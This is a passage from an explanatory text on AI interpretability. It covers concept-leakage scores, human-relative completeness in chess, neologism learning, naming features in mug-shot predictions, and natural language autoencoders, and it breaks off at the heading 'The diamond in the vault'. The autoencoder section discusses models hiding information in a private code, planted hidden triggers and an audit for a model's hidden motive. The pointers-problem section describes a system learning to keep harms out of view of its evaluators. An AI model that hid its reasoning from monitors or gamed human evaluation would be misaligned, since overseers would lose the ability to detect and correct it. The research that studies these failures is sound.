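A high completeness score is misleading if the concept values carry more information than their names imply. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of this extra information. In both, c is the true value of a concept, ĉ is the model's prediction of it and Y is the answer. I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b.

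The concepts-task leakage score, or CTL, measures extra information about the answer:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y) )

The interconcept leakage score, or ICL, measures extra information that two concepts carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) )

A model's overall scores are the averages over its concepts and over its pairs of concepts.

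In the leaky model with A and U, the true value of A gives 0.31 bits of information about the answer, while the predicted value determines the answer and so gives all 0.81 bits. The CTL is the difference, 0.5 bits, divided by 0.81, or 0.62. The completeness score is 1, but this CTL is a sign that the unit achieves that score by carrying information beyond A.

ICL can be above zero even when the true concepts share no information. Suppose two unrelated concepts are each present in half of all photos. The first unit outputs a different value for each of the four combinations of the concepts, and the second outputs only whether its own concept is present. The first unit has two bits of entropy, the second has one, and they share one bit, so the ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

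Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models that differed greatly in leakage but had almost the same accuracy. In one pair, both models classified computer-generated images of shapes perfectly and got every concept right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model's accuracy did not drop, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points. Both leakage scores were clearly higher for the second model. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is a useful but imprecise guide to how a model will respond to corrections.

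The researchers also removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, and leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. But it also rose in seven of nine comparisons when every concept was available and the final part of the model was too simple for the task. A rise in leakage therefore does not by itself show that a concept is missing.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues found in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that the two kinds of leakage tend to occur together, at least in a model that sorts news articles by text and photo. Concepts that the model detected poorly leaked more about the answer. They turned CTL into a training loss, squaring the difference so that the model is also penalized when a unit carries too little information. Their formula for ICL divides by slightly different quantities, so its values are not directly comparable with those of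 Parisini and colleagues.

Both scores measure concepts singly or in pairs, so they can miss information that only a combination carries. Suppose one unit contains a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 at random, and another unit contains a copy of this bit that is flipped whenever U is present. If U is present half the time, each hidden bit is random on its own, and neither helps to predict the other. Both leakage scores are therefore zero, yet comparing the two bits reveals whether U is present. This is another case of the XOR problem. Ordinary training gives a model little reason to hide information this way, but the example shows that a zero score doesn't prove a concept layer is clean.

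### A low leakage score from a model that bypassed its concepts

*Measuring What Matters* gives a more practical example of a misleading score. In the benchmark, models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. The researchers wrote the rule that assigns the types, so they know exactly which concepts matter. One is whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. Feet come in ten varieties, but the training pictures contain only six.

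The researchers then imitated annotators who do not know the rule and list the six varieties of foot they have seen. For a robot with one of the other four varieties, all six concepts are false, so the list doesn't show whether its feet are pointy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model with every concept corrected was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest. With a single concept for pointy feet, the figures were 91% and 93%.

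The table compares four designs trained on the incomplete list. Accuracy is for the model before any corrections.

| Design | CTL | ICL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% |

Going by the leakage scores alone, the energy-based design looks the most faithful to its concepts. In fact, until somebody makes a correction, it predicts the robot's type directly from the picture. Its concept predictions leak almost nothing because the answer does not pass through them. A residual could have the same effect, since these scores examine only the named units. Leakage scores are therefore informative only after someone has established that the answer actually depends on the concepts. (The researchers computed them from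 a single training run of each design, which matters less for the bypass than for the smaller differences between the other designs.)

The concept embedding design represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, which leaves room for extra information. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could predict from these lists whether the feet were pointy with about 99% accuracy. But a probe trained on familiar feet was right only 30–90% of the time on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The model's own accuracy also dropped, from about 90% on robots with familiar feet to 71–83% on the others. The lists contained the missing information, but in a form that the final part of the model had not learned to use.

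The completeness score here would depend on which robots g trains on. If they include the unfamiliar varieties, g can learn to extract the foot shape, which raises the score even though the model makes little use of that information.

Another test in the benchmark doesn't need true labels, so researchers can use it even when the leaked information corresponds to nothing people have named. The researchers replaced a model's concept scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers, so that no concept's value changed. For an ordinary bottleneck model whose concepts a language model had written, this lowered accuracy on the robots they edited by 7.8 percentage points, the same drop as entering the true labels caused. The model must have relied on details of the scores that the yes-or-no answers removed.

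### Reading a shortfall

A set of named concepts may score below 1 because the model uses a concept that people lack, but several other causes would produce the same score.

The decoder that turns concepts into answers may be too weak. When Parisini and colleagues gave a linear decoder the true value of every concept but made the task non-linear, its accuracy on three synthetic datasets was only 69–86%. On one dataset, this reduced accuracy more than removing concepts from the original task, which left accuracy at 79%. They recommend training several decoders, from simple to very flexible, on the true concept values. If even the most flexible decoder fails despite having enough training data, the concept set is probably incomplete.

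The list of concepts may also lose how they fit together. One photo might show a person in a red hat and a blue coat, and another a person in a blue hat and a red coat. Both photos give the same list of red, blue, hat and coat, so no decoder can use it to tell them apart. The difference is easy to put into words, but the list doesn't record which color goes with which garment. Yeh and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring each concept separately for every part of an image. A list of concepts would lose much more in chess, where the value of a piece depends on its relations to many others.

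If researchers can rule out these causes and poor detection, some information really is missing, but the score doesn't show whether people could name it. In the example with A and U, the completeness of A is the same whether U is a reptile's scales, which someone forgot to list, or a pattern nobody has noticed. Researchers can ask experts for more concepts and see if the score rises, which would mean that people could name part of what was missing. If the score stops rising below 1, the experts may have run out of concepts or just stopped trying, so the remaining gap is only a place to start looking for machine-only concepts.

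### Full scores from concepts nobody understands

A high score can also be uninformative when an algorithm discovered the concepts. Yeh and colleagues warn that if completeness is high but people can't make sense of the concepts, the network may be relying on ideas that are hard to explain. The third of their four movie concepts is vague. Its most frequent words include "movies", "like", "see" and "character", and the researchers say only that it seems to discuss the plot.

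A layer with 100 activations can be rebuilt exactly from its products with any 100 independent vectors, just as 100 independent equations determine 100 unknowns. Even 100 random vectors would therefore get a score of 1, as long as g is flexible enough and receives the products unchanged. Smaller sets are a stricter test. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, vectors found without optimizing for completeness scored much lower than vectors optimized for it.

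Economists face a similar problem. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that prospect theory might score 95% because it describes people well, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports restrictiveness alongside completeness. According to *Theory as data compression* (2026), restrictiveness measures how well a theory can fit artificial datasets, and a theory that fits all of them rules nothing out.

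*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adds that the usual score is based on a theory's best-fitting version, however many poorly fitting versions the theory allows. The score for concepts is generous in the same way because it uses the best g that training can find. A simple control is to compute the score for the same number of random vectors. If they scored nearly as high as the discovered concepts, the concepts' high score would come from the number of vectors and the power of g.

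Even with such a control, people have to look at the concepts to find out whether they are intelligible. Yeh and colleagues ran a test with artificial images in which only five of 15 shapes mattered. They showed people examples of each discovered concept, and the participants identified all five shapes correctly, but these were shapes that people already knew. Researchers can also start from written descriptions and measure how much of the variance in a model's activations the text explains, which at least ensures that everything counted has a description.

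### Completeness relative to human performance

Completeness scores have another weakness when applied to superhuman models, because most of what a model does may be ordinary. The following chess example and the score based on it are invented for illustration, and the score is not taken from the literature.

Suppose a program M plays better than any person. Researchers build a second player, C, that chooses its moves using only named concepts. In 95% of positions, C picks the same move as M. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice would match about 3% of the time. After correcting for chance, the completeness of the named concepts is still 0.95 to two decimal places.

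Now suppose top grandmasters play as well as M in those 95% of positions, and M's whole advantage lies in the other 5%, where C plays the move a grandmaster would play. C is then only as strong as a grandmaster, so the named concepts capture none of what makes M superhuman, even though they recover 95% of its moves.

In a 40-move game, five percent comes to two moves on average. If each of those moves lowers C's expected score by a tenth of a point, C would score 0.3 per game against M instead of the 0.5 that an equal opponent would get, a gap of about 147 Elo points.

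A score that reflects this would use the human level as its baseline instead of random play:

μ = (V_C − V_H) / (V_M − V_H)

Here V is a player's expected score per game against a fixed opponent, and H is the best human player. The formula has the same form as the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues. It gives 0 if the named concepts support only human-level play and 1 if they support everything M can do. With M as the opponent, V_M is 0.5 and the other two expected scores are 0.3, so μ is 0.

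To see how μ relates to the share of matching moves, let p be the share of moves on which C differs from M, and let d be the average cost of such a move. Over a game of n moves, C loses about npd points compared with M. If the human loses L points per move, the human's total loss is nL. The numerator of μ is then nL − npd and the denominator is nL, so

μ = 1 − pd/L

Completeness depends only on p, whereas μ also depends on how much worse the differing moves are. In the example, L is 0.2/40, or 0.005. The table holds L at this value and varies the other two.

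| Moves that match M | Cost of each other move | Completeness | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.005 | 0.79 | 0.8 |

A completeness of 0.95 is compatible with recovering all of M's advantage or none of it. The player in the last row matches far fewer of M's moves than the player in the first row but is much stronger, because when it plays a different move, that move is nearly as good as M's.

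A real set of positions could easily produce a case like the first row, because many chess positions have an obvious move. Fudenberg and colleagues observed a related effect in experiments where people play simple strategy games. One theory of how people choose was 68% complete on a broad set of games, but 97% complete on games where a simple line of reasoning strongly favors one action. Easy positions can similarly raise the completeness of named concepts without adding evidence about hard positions.

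The same reasoning applies to accuracy. If a diagnostic model is right 99% of the time, and both specialists and a version of the model limited to named concepts are right 95% of the time, that version's completeness is 0.45/0.49, or 0.92, when the baseline is a coin flip and zero when the baseline is the specialists.

Measuring μ would be harder than measuring completeness. The value lost on separate moves adds up only approximately, and after one different move, C may reach positions that M would have avoided, so researchers would have to let C play whole games. If single results vary with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, 400 games would determine V_C to within about 0.02, which is an error of 0.1 in μ even if the other two values are known exactly. The result also depends on who counts as the best human, and it can change as people learn from the machine.

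C and M would also need the same search procedure. Otherwise C might play worse only because it looks at fewer continuations. With equal search, a μ near 1 would be strong evidence that named concepts are enough for superhuman play and that M's advantage comes from computing power. A μ near 0 would show that C lacks something important, but that could still be a familiar concept that C detects badly or combines wrongly. The positions where C makes its worst moves would be good candidates for closer study, like the positions Schut and colleagues chose because two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about them.

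## Putting machine concepts into words

Even if researchers know where a model goes beyond the concepts people have named, they still have to find out what it uses there and how to describe it. They have tried four methods, which differ in their starting point and in how they check the result.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neologisms | Example answers that share a concept | A new word and the model's description of it | Whether the description changes the model's behavior as the word does |
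| Contrasting examples | Pairs of pictures that differ in a model's prediction | A feature that people name | Whether other people's ratings of the feature track the prediction |
| Word matching | Unnamed units and a bank of words | The nearest word for each unit | Accuracy on the task |
| Natural language autoencoders | An activation | A few paragraphs of text | Whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the text |

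### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues base their case for neologisms on how people communicate with words. The words that stay in use are general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" is too vague to help much. Words for machine concepts might have a similar level of detail, between a record of every number in the network and a list of its inputs and outputs. People can also combine new words with old ones to express thoughts that nobody has had before.

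A new word may also prevent the common mistake of assuming that a machine's concept is the same as the human one. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write *sentiment* with a small M for machine, as a reminder that it may not match the human concept.

People often learn new things without coining a word, by combining existing words into a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but they argue for new words because they think the descriptions would be too clumsy to use. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to explain what they meant every time, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

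This reply is a large concession, because if a long enough description can convey any machine concept, people can understand AI with their existing vocabulary, and new words only make it easier. Unlike "house", a word for a machine concept would also be of little use until people had a way to learn what it means.

### Training one new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) try to learn the meaning from the model itself. A language model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers add one token, initialize it with the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate", and freeze everything else in the model. They then add "Give me a ___ answer" to questions such as "How do I get promoted?", with the new word in the blank.

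Each question comes with one answer that shows the concept and one ordinary answer. Training adjusts the new embedding to make the first answer more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the ordinary one. Only this embedding changes, so everything the model learns about the concept has to fit in that one list of numbers.

The researchers tested seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, with 2,100 training examples for each. They measured how far the new word moved the model from its usual behavior towards the examples:

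(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, which works out to about two sentences per answer.

Next, the researchers ask Gemma what the word means. They either request synonyms or ask twelve open questions, such as what characterizes these answers. A larger model condenses the replies to those questions into a longer description. Gemma never saw a description of the word during training, so it could be making one up. To check, the researchers replace the word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measure the same behavior again.

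| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions work nearly as well as the words, so Gemma can often put into English what it learned from examples alone. But a description can score highly and still be wrong. The description for wrong answers, which scored 127%, is an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. This does produce wrong answers, but the training examples were presumably readable answers that contained mistakes. Someone who relied on the description would misunderstand the word, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

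### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

In an early experiment with the single-sentence concept, Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms for the new word. This made little sense to the researchers, but they tried asking for "a lack answer". Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. Its lack answer about tiramisu was more or less a list of three ingredients followed by "Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model that had never encountered the neologism, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

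Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated to the neologism but that affects models in much the same way. Another example is "unrivaled". Asking for an unrivaled answer closes 25% of the gap towards flattery.

"Lack" seems to mean brevity to these models more than it means a single sentence, since Gemma still wrote about 16 sentences. The usage is not completely alien, because a person asked for a "lack" answer might also guess that something should be left out. Some of the effect may come from the rest of the phrase, since asking for an "accurate" answer, a word the researchers picked as a neutral starting point, closes 27% of the gap towards short answers. Testing random adjectives would show how much of the shortening is due to "lack" itself.

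The concept here is familiar and only the use of the word is strange, so "lack" is not evidence of a machine-only concept. But a model asked to explain such a concept could likewise use ordinary words in senses that people do not share. Its description would pass the test, because it affects the model in the right way, but would still mislead human readers.

Most of the concepts in these experiments came from people, who taught them to the model. The researchers also trained a word for a concept that came closer to originating in a model, namely answers to which Gemini assigns a clearly higher probability than to a reference answer. With this word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it saw five examples in the prompt. People can define this property but would struggle to recognize it in a text. They can use the word to request such answers without learning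 what the answers have in common.

The method also requires a model that can produce language. AlphaZero could learn a new input that stands for one of its concepts, but it couldn't explain in words what the input means. People have to describe the concepts of such models themselves.

### Naming what an algorithm sees in mug shots

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) had people describe what an algorithm had learned about American judges. They trained the algorithm to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge would jail the defendant until trial or send them home. It predicts judges' decisions, not whether defendants are dangerous. The pixels alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in those decisions.

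Previously known factors together explain 22.3% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions. These are age, gender, race, skin color and features from earlier psychology research, such as how trustworthy a face looks. To find out what explains the rest, the researchers generated artificial faces, because two real mug shots differ in too many ways. They altered each face to change the predicted chance of jail while keeping the face as similar as possible. In one pair, the predicted chance was 13% for one version and 41% for the other.

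They showed 54 people 50 such pairs each. The participants guessed which face the algorithm rated as more likely to be jailed, and after each guess they learned the right answer. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. With pairs of real mug shots, people were right only 51.4% of the time. Finally, the participants described the difference they had seen, and nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

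The researchers left the naming to outsiders because people can read almost anything into an ambiguous picture, as they do with inkblots. They had a separate group of 343 people rate nearly 33,000 real mug shots for grooming, without seeing the altered faces. These ratings correlated with the algorithm's predictions, so the outsiders had found a real pattern.

To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new version of the algorithm on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed. The difference people named most often in the faces it produced was how heavy or full the face was. Judges were more likely to release both defendants with fuller faces and those who were well-groomed.

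| Features | Variation in the algorithm's predictions explained |
|---|---|
| Previously known features | 22.3% |
| Well-groomed | 2.5% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% |
| Both new features | 6.0% |
| Known and new features together | 27% |

The features matter in practice, even though these percentages are small. The best-groomed quarter of defendants went to jail 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, a larger gap than the 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

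About 73% of the variation in the predictions remains unexplained. Imprecise ratings account for little of this. Two people's grooming ratings of the same photo have a correlation of only 0.14, but the photos used for the analysis had an average of 10.8 ratings each. If the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of the average is

10.8 × 0.14 / (1 + 9.8 × 0.14) ≈ 0.64

With perfect ratings, grooming would therefore explain about 2.5/0.64, or 3.9%, instead of 2.5%.

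At least some of the rest must come from something relevant to judges' decisions that nobody has named, though some could be quirks of the algorithm. All the named features together, along with people's guesses about who would be jailed, explain 2.2% of the variation in the judges' decisions. Adding the algorithm's prediction raises this to 3.9%. Both figures are low because single decisions are hard to predict.

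The concepts people did name were ordinary ones in an unexpected role. When Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, nobody mentioned any aspect of the defendant's appearance except race. The staff knew what a well-groomed person looks like but did not connect grooming with who gets jailed. Similarly, eye doctors knew about blood vessels in the retina but not how these vessels differ between the sexes.

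The procedure favors concepts that already have words because it looks for a description that many participants share. If two faces differed in a way that has no word, participants would probably describe the difference inconsistently, but they might still learn to pick the right face. That combination would suggest that they had learned to see something they could not name, and would be a good reason to coin a word for it.

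### Matching unnamed units to a bank of words

A program can also find the word. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with CLIP, a network that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers in the same space. Each word is then a direction in that space, and a photo can be scored for the word "wing" in the same way as for a concept vector.

They begin with a concept bottleneck that uses a few hundred simple words, then add a residual of, say, ten unnamed vectors and train these to improve accuracy. In the last stage, the program replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time. Each replacement v has to keep the accuracy high while staying close to words in a large bank of nouns and adjectives. The second goal enters the training as a penalty,

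L_sim = 1 − average cosine similarity between v and its five nearest words

where cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The method produced "nectar", which helped the model distinguish honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough", which helped it distinguish hawthorn fruit from peaches. The table shows how much adding such words helped on three tasks. The last column compares the improvement with the gap between the original word list and an unrestricted classifier that uses all of CLIP's numbers.

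| Task | Original words | With discovered words | Unrestricted | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 70% |
| Fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% | 75% |
| Birds | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% | 21% |

For animals and fruit, people have words for most of what the first list lacked. But the method could hardly have found anything else, because the bank contains only human words and every vector has a nearest one. Even if a residual vector represented a concept only the machine has, the program would still pull it towards existing words and report the closest.

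The label may also be wrong about what the model uses. A photo seldom shows nectar, so a vector near that word may respond to the flower behind the insect. In that case, the model could misclassify a dragonfly on a flower as a honeybee. One could test the label by replacing v with CLIP's vector for "nectar" and seeing whether accuracy drops.

Accuracy should fall when the bank cannot express a concept, which could explain the bird results. Shang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that common words do not capture the fine differences between species, and suggest a more specialized bank. An older bottleneck design that learned from birders' own attributes reached 65.1%, which suggests that better words help somewhat, but it also fell well short of 72.1%.

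### Describing an activation in sentences

Single words describe an activation only crudely, so the AI company Anthropic uses whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make two modified copies of the language model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation as if it were a word in its prompt and writes a text about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone.

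The two copies first train on guesses from another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads passages that break off at a random point and lists what a language model would probably be considering there. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Then the two train together. This stage rewards the verbalizer more the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, and penalizes it for drifting too far from its earlier style. The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is accurate or even readable. In early runs without the guesses, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

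The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average over many texts. It works like the r² that McGrath and colleagues used to score their probes, except that it compares whole activations instead of single values. Suppose the average is (1, 1), the original (3, 1) and the rebuilt activation (2, 1). The squared error is 1 and the squared distance from the average is 4, so the FVE is 0.75.

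The pairs typically reach 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the guesses. Joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A replication on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.70, while Anthropic obtained 0.75 for the same model with five times as many documents. Even at 0.75, the typical error is half the typical distance from the average.

### Tests for a private code

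Two networks that train together could develop a private code that only looks like English. The reconstructor might learn to extract information from the order of the paragraphs. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. All of these changes lowered the FVE only slightly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model rewrite the texts and also found little loss. The rewriting moved the result only 2.1% of the distance to the text for a different activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a check that compares the usual reconstructor with one that did not train alongside the verbalizer.

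The texts are also somewhat connected to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had to complete the rhyme. It normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in that text to a mouse, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

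In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected mismatched training data, and they found some. People learned something useful from the texts, although the idea was a familiar one.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

The verbalizer also makes things up. For the rhyme about the carrot, it quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Its claims about a passage's general theme are more reliable. For Opus 4.6, 64% of these were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), advises reading the verbalizer's texts for their themes and confirming any finding by other methods.

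A text can be mostly false and still produce a reconstruction with a high FVE. The replication on Qwen2.5-7B tested this by asking Claude for false guesses in the first stage of training. The resulting pair reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the ordinary pair's 0.70, but only 0.7% of its claims about the passages were plausible. For the ordinary pair, the figure was 7.6%, and its claims had become less plausible during joint training.

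Part of the explanation may be that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A pair that learned only from the final paragraph of each guess, which is about that word, reached 0.67. Most of the reconstruction may therefore depend on a small part of the text, and errors in the rest may have little effect. The false claims might also carry information if they vary with the passage in a regular way. For example, the reconstructor could learn that a guess about medieval pottery tends to mean the passage is a recipe.

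Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could detect a change to a single claim. In 320 comparisons, the reconstructor always matched an activation better with its own text than with the text for a different activation. But when the alternative was the same text with one claim made false, the original matched better only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than guessing. The test may be somewhat unfair because it treats the verbalizer's text as true. If the original claim was itself made up, there is no reason to expect it to match better than another falsehood.

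Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes what the activation does. For example, "the building across from the station" may be enough to pick out a hospital without telling the reader anything about medicine. They are similarly cautious about experiments that edit the text. If an edit changes the model's behavior, the activation is connected with that behavior, but it could still be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards some output.

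### What the unexplained variance could be

An FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. Several more ordinary explanations could account for this remainder, so it is not a reliable estimate of how much the model represents that people have no words for.

The text may just be too short. The verbalizer has fewer than 500 tokens, which is not enough to report everything about a long document, even if every detail has a name. Training may also have stopped too early, since the FVE was still rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Some of the variance may also be noise that the model never uses.

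Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model has information it cannot put into words. For example, a model may be unable to describe a hidden trigger that someone has planted in it to make it misbehave, even though other methods can detect the trigger in the activations. The same could be true of a machine-only concept. The penalty for drifting from the earlier style makes this more likely, because it discourages the verbalizer from inventing a word when no existing one fits.

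Researchers could narrow this down by running the language model with the rebuilt activation in place of the original. If its predictions stayed the same, the missing part would not matter for them. If they got worse, researchers could repeat the test using a verbalizer with a higher word limit. Information that the model needs but no amount of extra text or training recovers would be a much better candidate for a machine-only concept than the unexplained variance as a whole.

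### Whether people understand the text

The explained part, as measured by the FVE, could also contain machine-only concepts. The reconstructor is a copy of the early and middle layers of the model under study, so it has whatever concepts the model uses to compute the activation. If the text quotes the original passage, the reconstructor can process the quotation much as the model processed the passage and arrive at nearly the same activation without a description of the concepts involved.

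Suppose someone built a verbalizer and reconstructor for AlphaZero, and the verbalizer described an activation by listing where every piece stands. The reconstructor could recompute the activation perfectly from that position, for an FVE of 1, but a grandmaster who read the same text would learn nothing about how AlphaZero evaluates the position.

Anthropic's verbalizers trained on passages longer than the texts they are allowed to write, so they cannot copy everything, but they do sometimes quote whole sentences. Good reconstruction therefore shows that a near-copy of the model can use the text, though a person might get much less from it.

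Some researchers use a reader that was not trained with the verbalizer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, turn an activation back into an approximation of the source text and evaluate the result with a separate question-answering model. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. This is a fairer test of the text, but it measures how well the text conveys what the passage was about, not how the model interpreted the passage.

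In a more practical test, Anthropic had an investigator use the texts to look for the hidden motive of a model that its researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with the texts and less than 3% of the time with other tools. However, the investigator was also a Claude model, so it might understand the texts in ways that people do not, as Gemini did with "lack".

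A direct test would need human readers. Researchers could give one group the verbalizer's texts for a set of inputs and another group only the inputs, then ask both to predict what the model will do with new inputs. If the first group did better, they would have learned something about the model from the texts that they could reuse. Schut and colleagues applied the same standard when they tested grandmasters on new puzzles.

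## Translating between a model's ontology and ours

A description of a machine concept can help people learn from a model or predict what it will do. But people also use human concepts to give AI systems goals and rules and to ask them questions. A rule such as "never harm a patient" constrains a model only if something in the model corresponds to harm and to patients. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to represent the world. When a model's ontology does not match the human one (an ontology mismatch), the model may have nothing that corresponds to the concepts in the rule.

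The translation problem is easy to miss in chess. AlphaZero's goal is checkmate, which the rules define by the position of the pieces, and the network receives that position as its input, so the goal means the same thing however strange the network's concepts become. Goals that involve health, theft or happiness are different, because a model has to infer these things and may do so using concepts of its own.

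### Goals in an outdated ontology

An agent may replace the ontology in which its programmers defined its goal, as de Blanc (2011) describes in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose the programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them.

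Programmers could avoid this by defining the goal through the agent's sensor readings, which mean the same in any ontology. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the room, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. The paper instead looks for a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. The utility of a new state s is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) U₀(r)

where U₀(r) is the utility of the old state r, φ(r | s) is the probability that s corresponds to r, and the sum runs over all old states. A program searches for the φ, and a second map in the other direction, that let each ontology best reproduce the other's predictions.

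In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map the program found in ten runs. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

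| New place | Matching old place | Utility, goal at right end | Utility, goal at second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives translation because the right end of the corridor produces its own sensor reading in both ontologies. The other goal partly spreads to the middle of the corridor, and someone has to decide whether standing there should count, because the two models don't determine it. The method also needs both ontologies written out as lists of states, which nobody has for a large neural network. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

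### The pointers problem

AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes a similar difficulty with human values in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly value things they infer, such as other people's happiness, rather than raw sensory data. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. People also care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out.

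Learning values from people's judgments of what they see is risky. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they overlook killings that the pictures don't show. The system could conclude that people mainly want mass killings to stay out of the news.

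Ideally, the system would use the true values of the variables, but those variables belong to the human model of the world, which may be wrong. For example, someone might value the happiness of ghosts. A system that adopts that person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model may contain no ghosts whose happiness the system could increase. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another model.

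Ghosts are an extreme case, but Wentworth expects many concepts to translate more easily. Trees in many places share a pattern, so examining one helps predict others. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice the same pattern.

### The diamond in the vault

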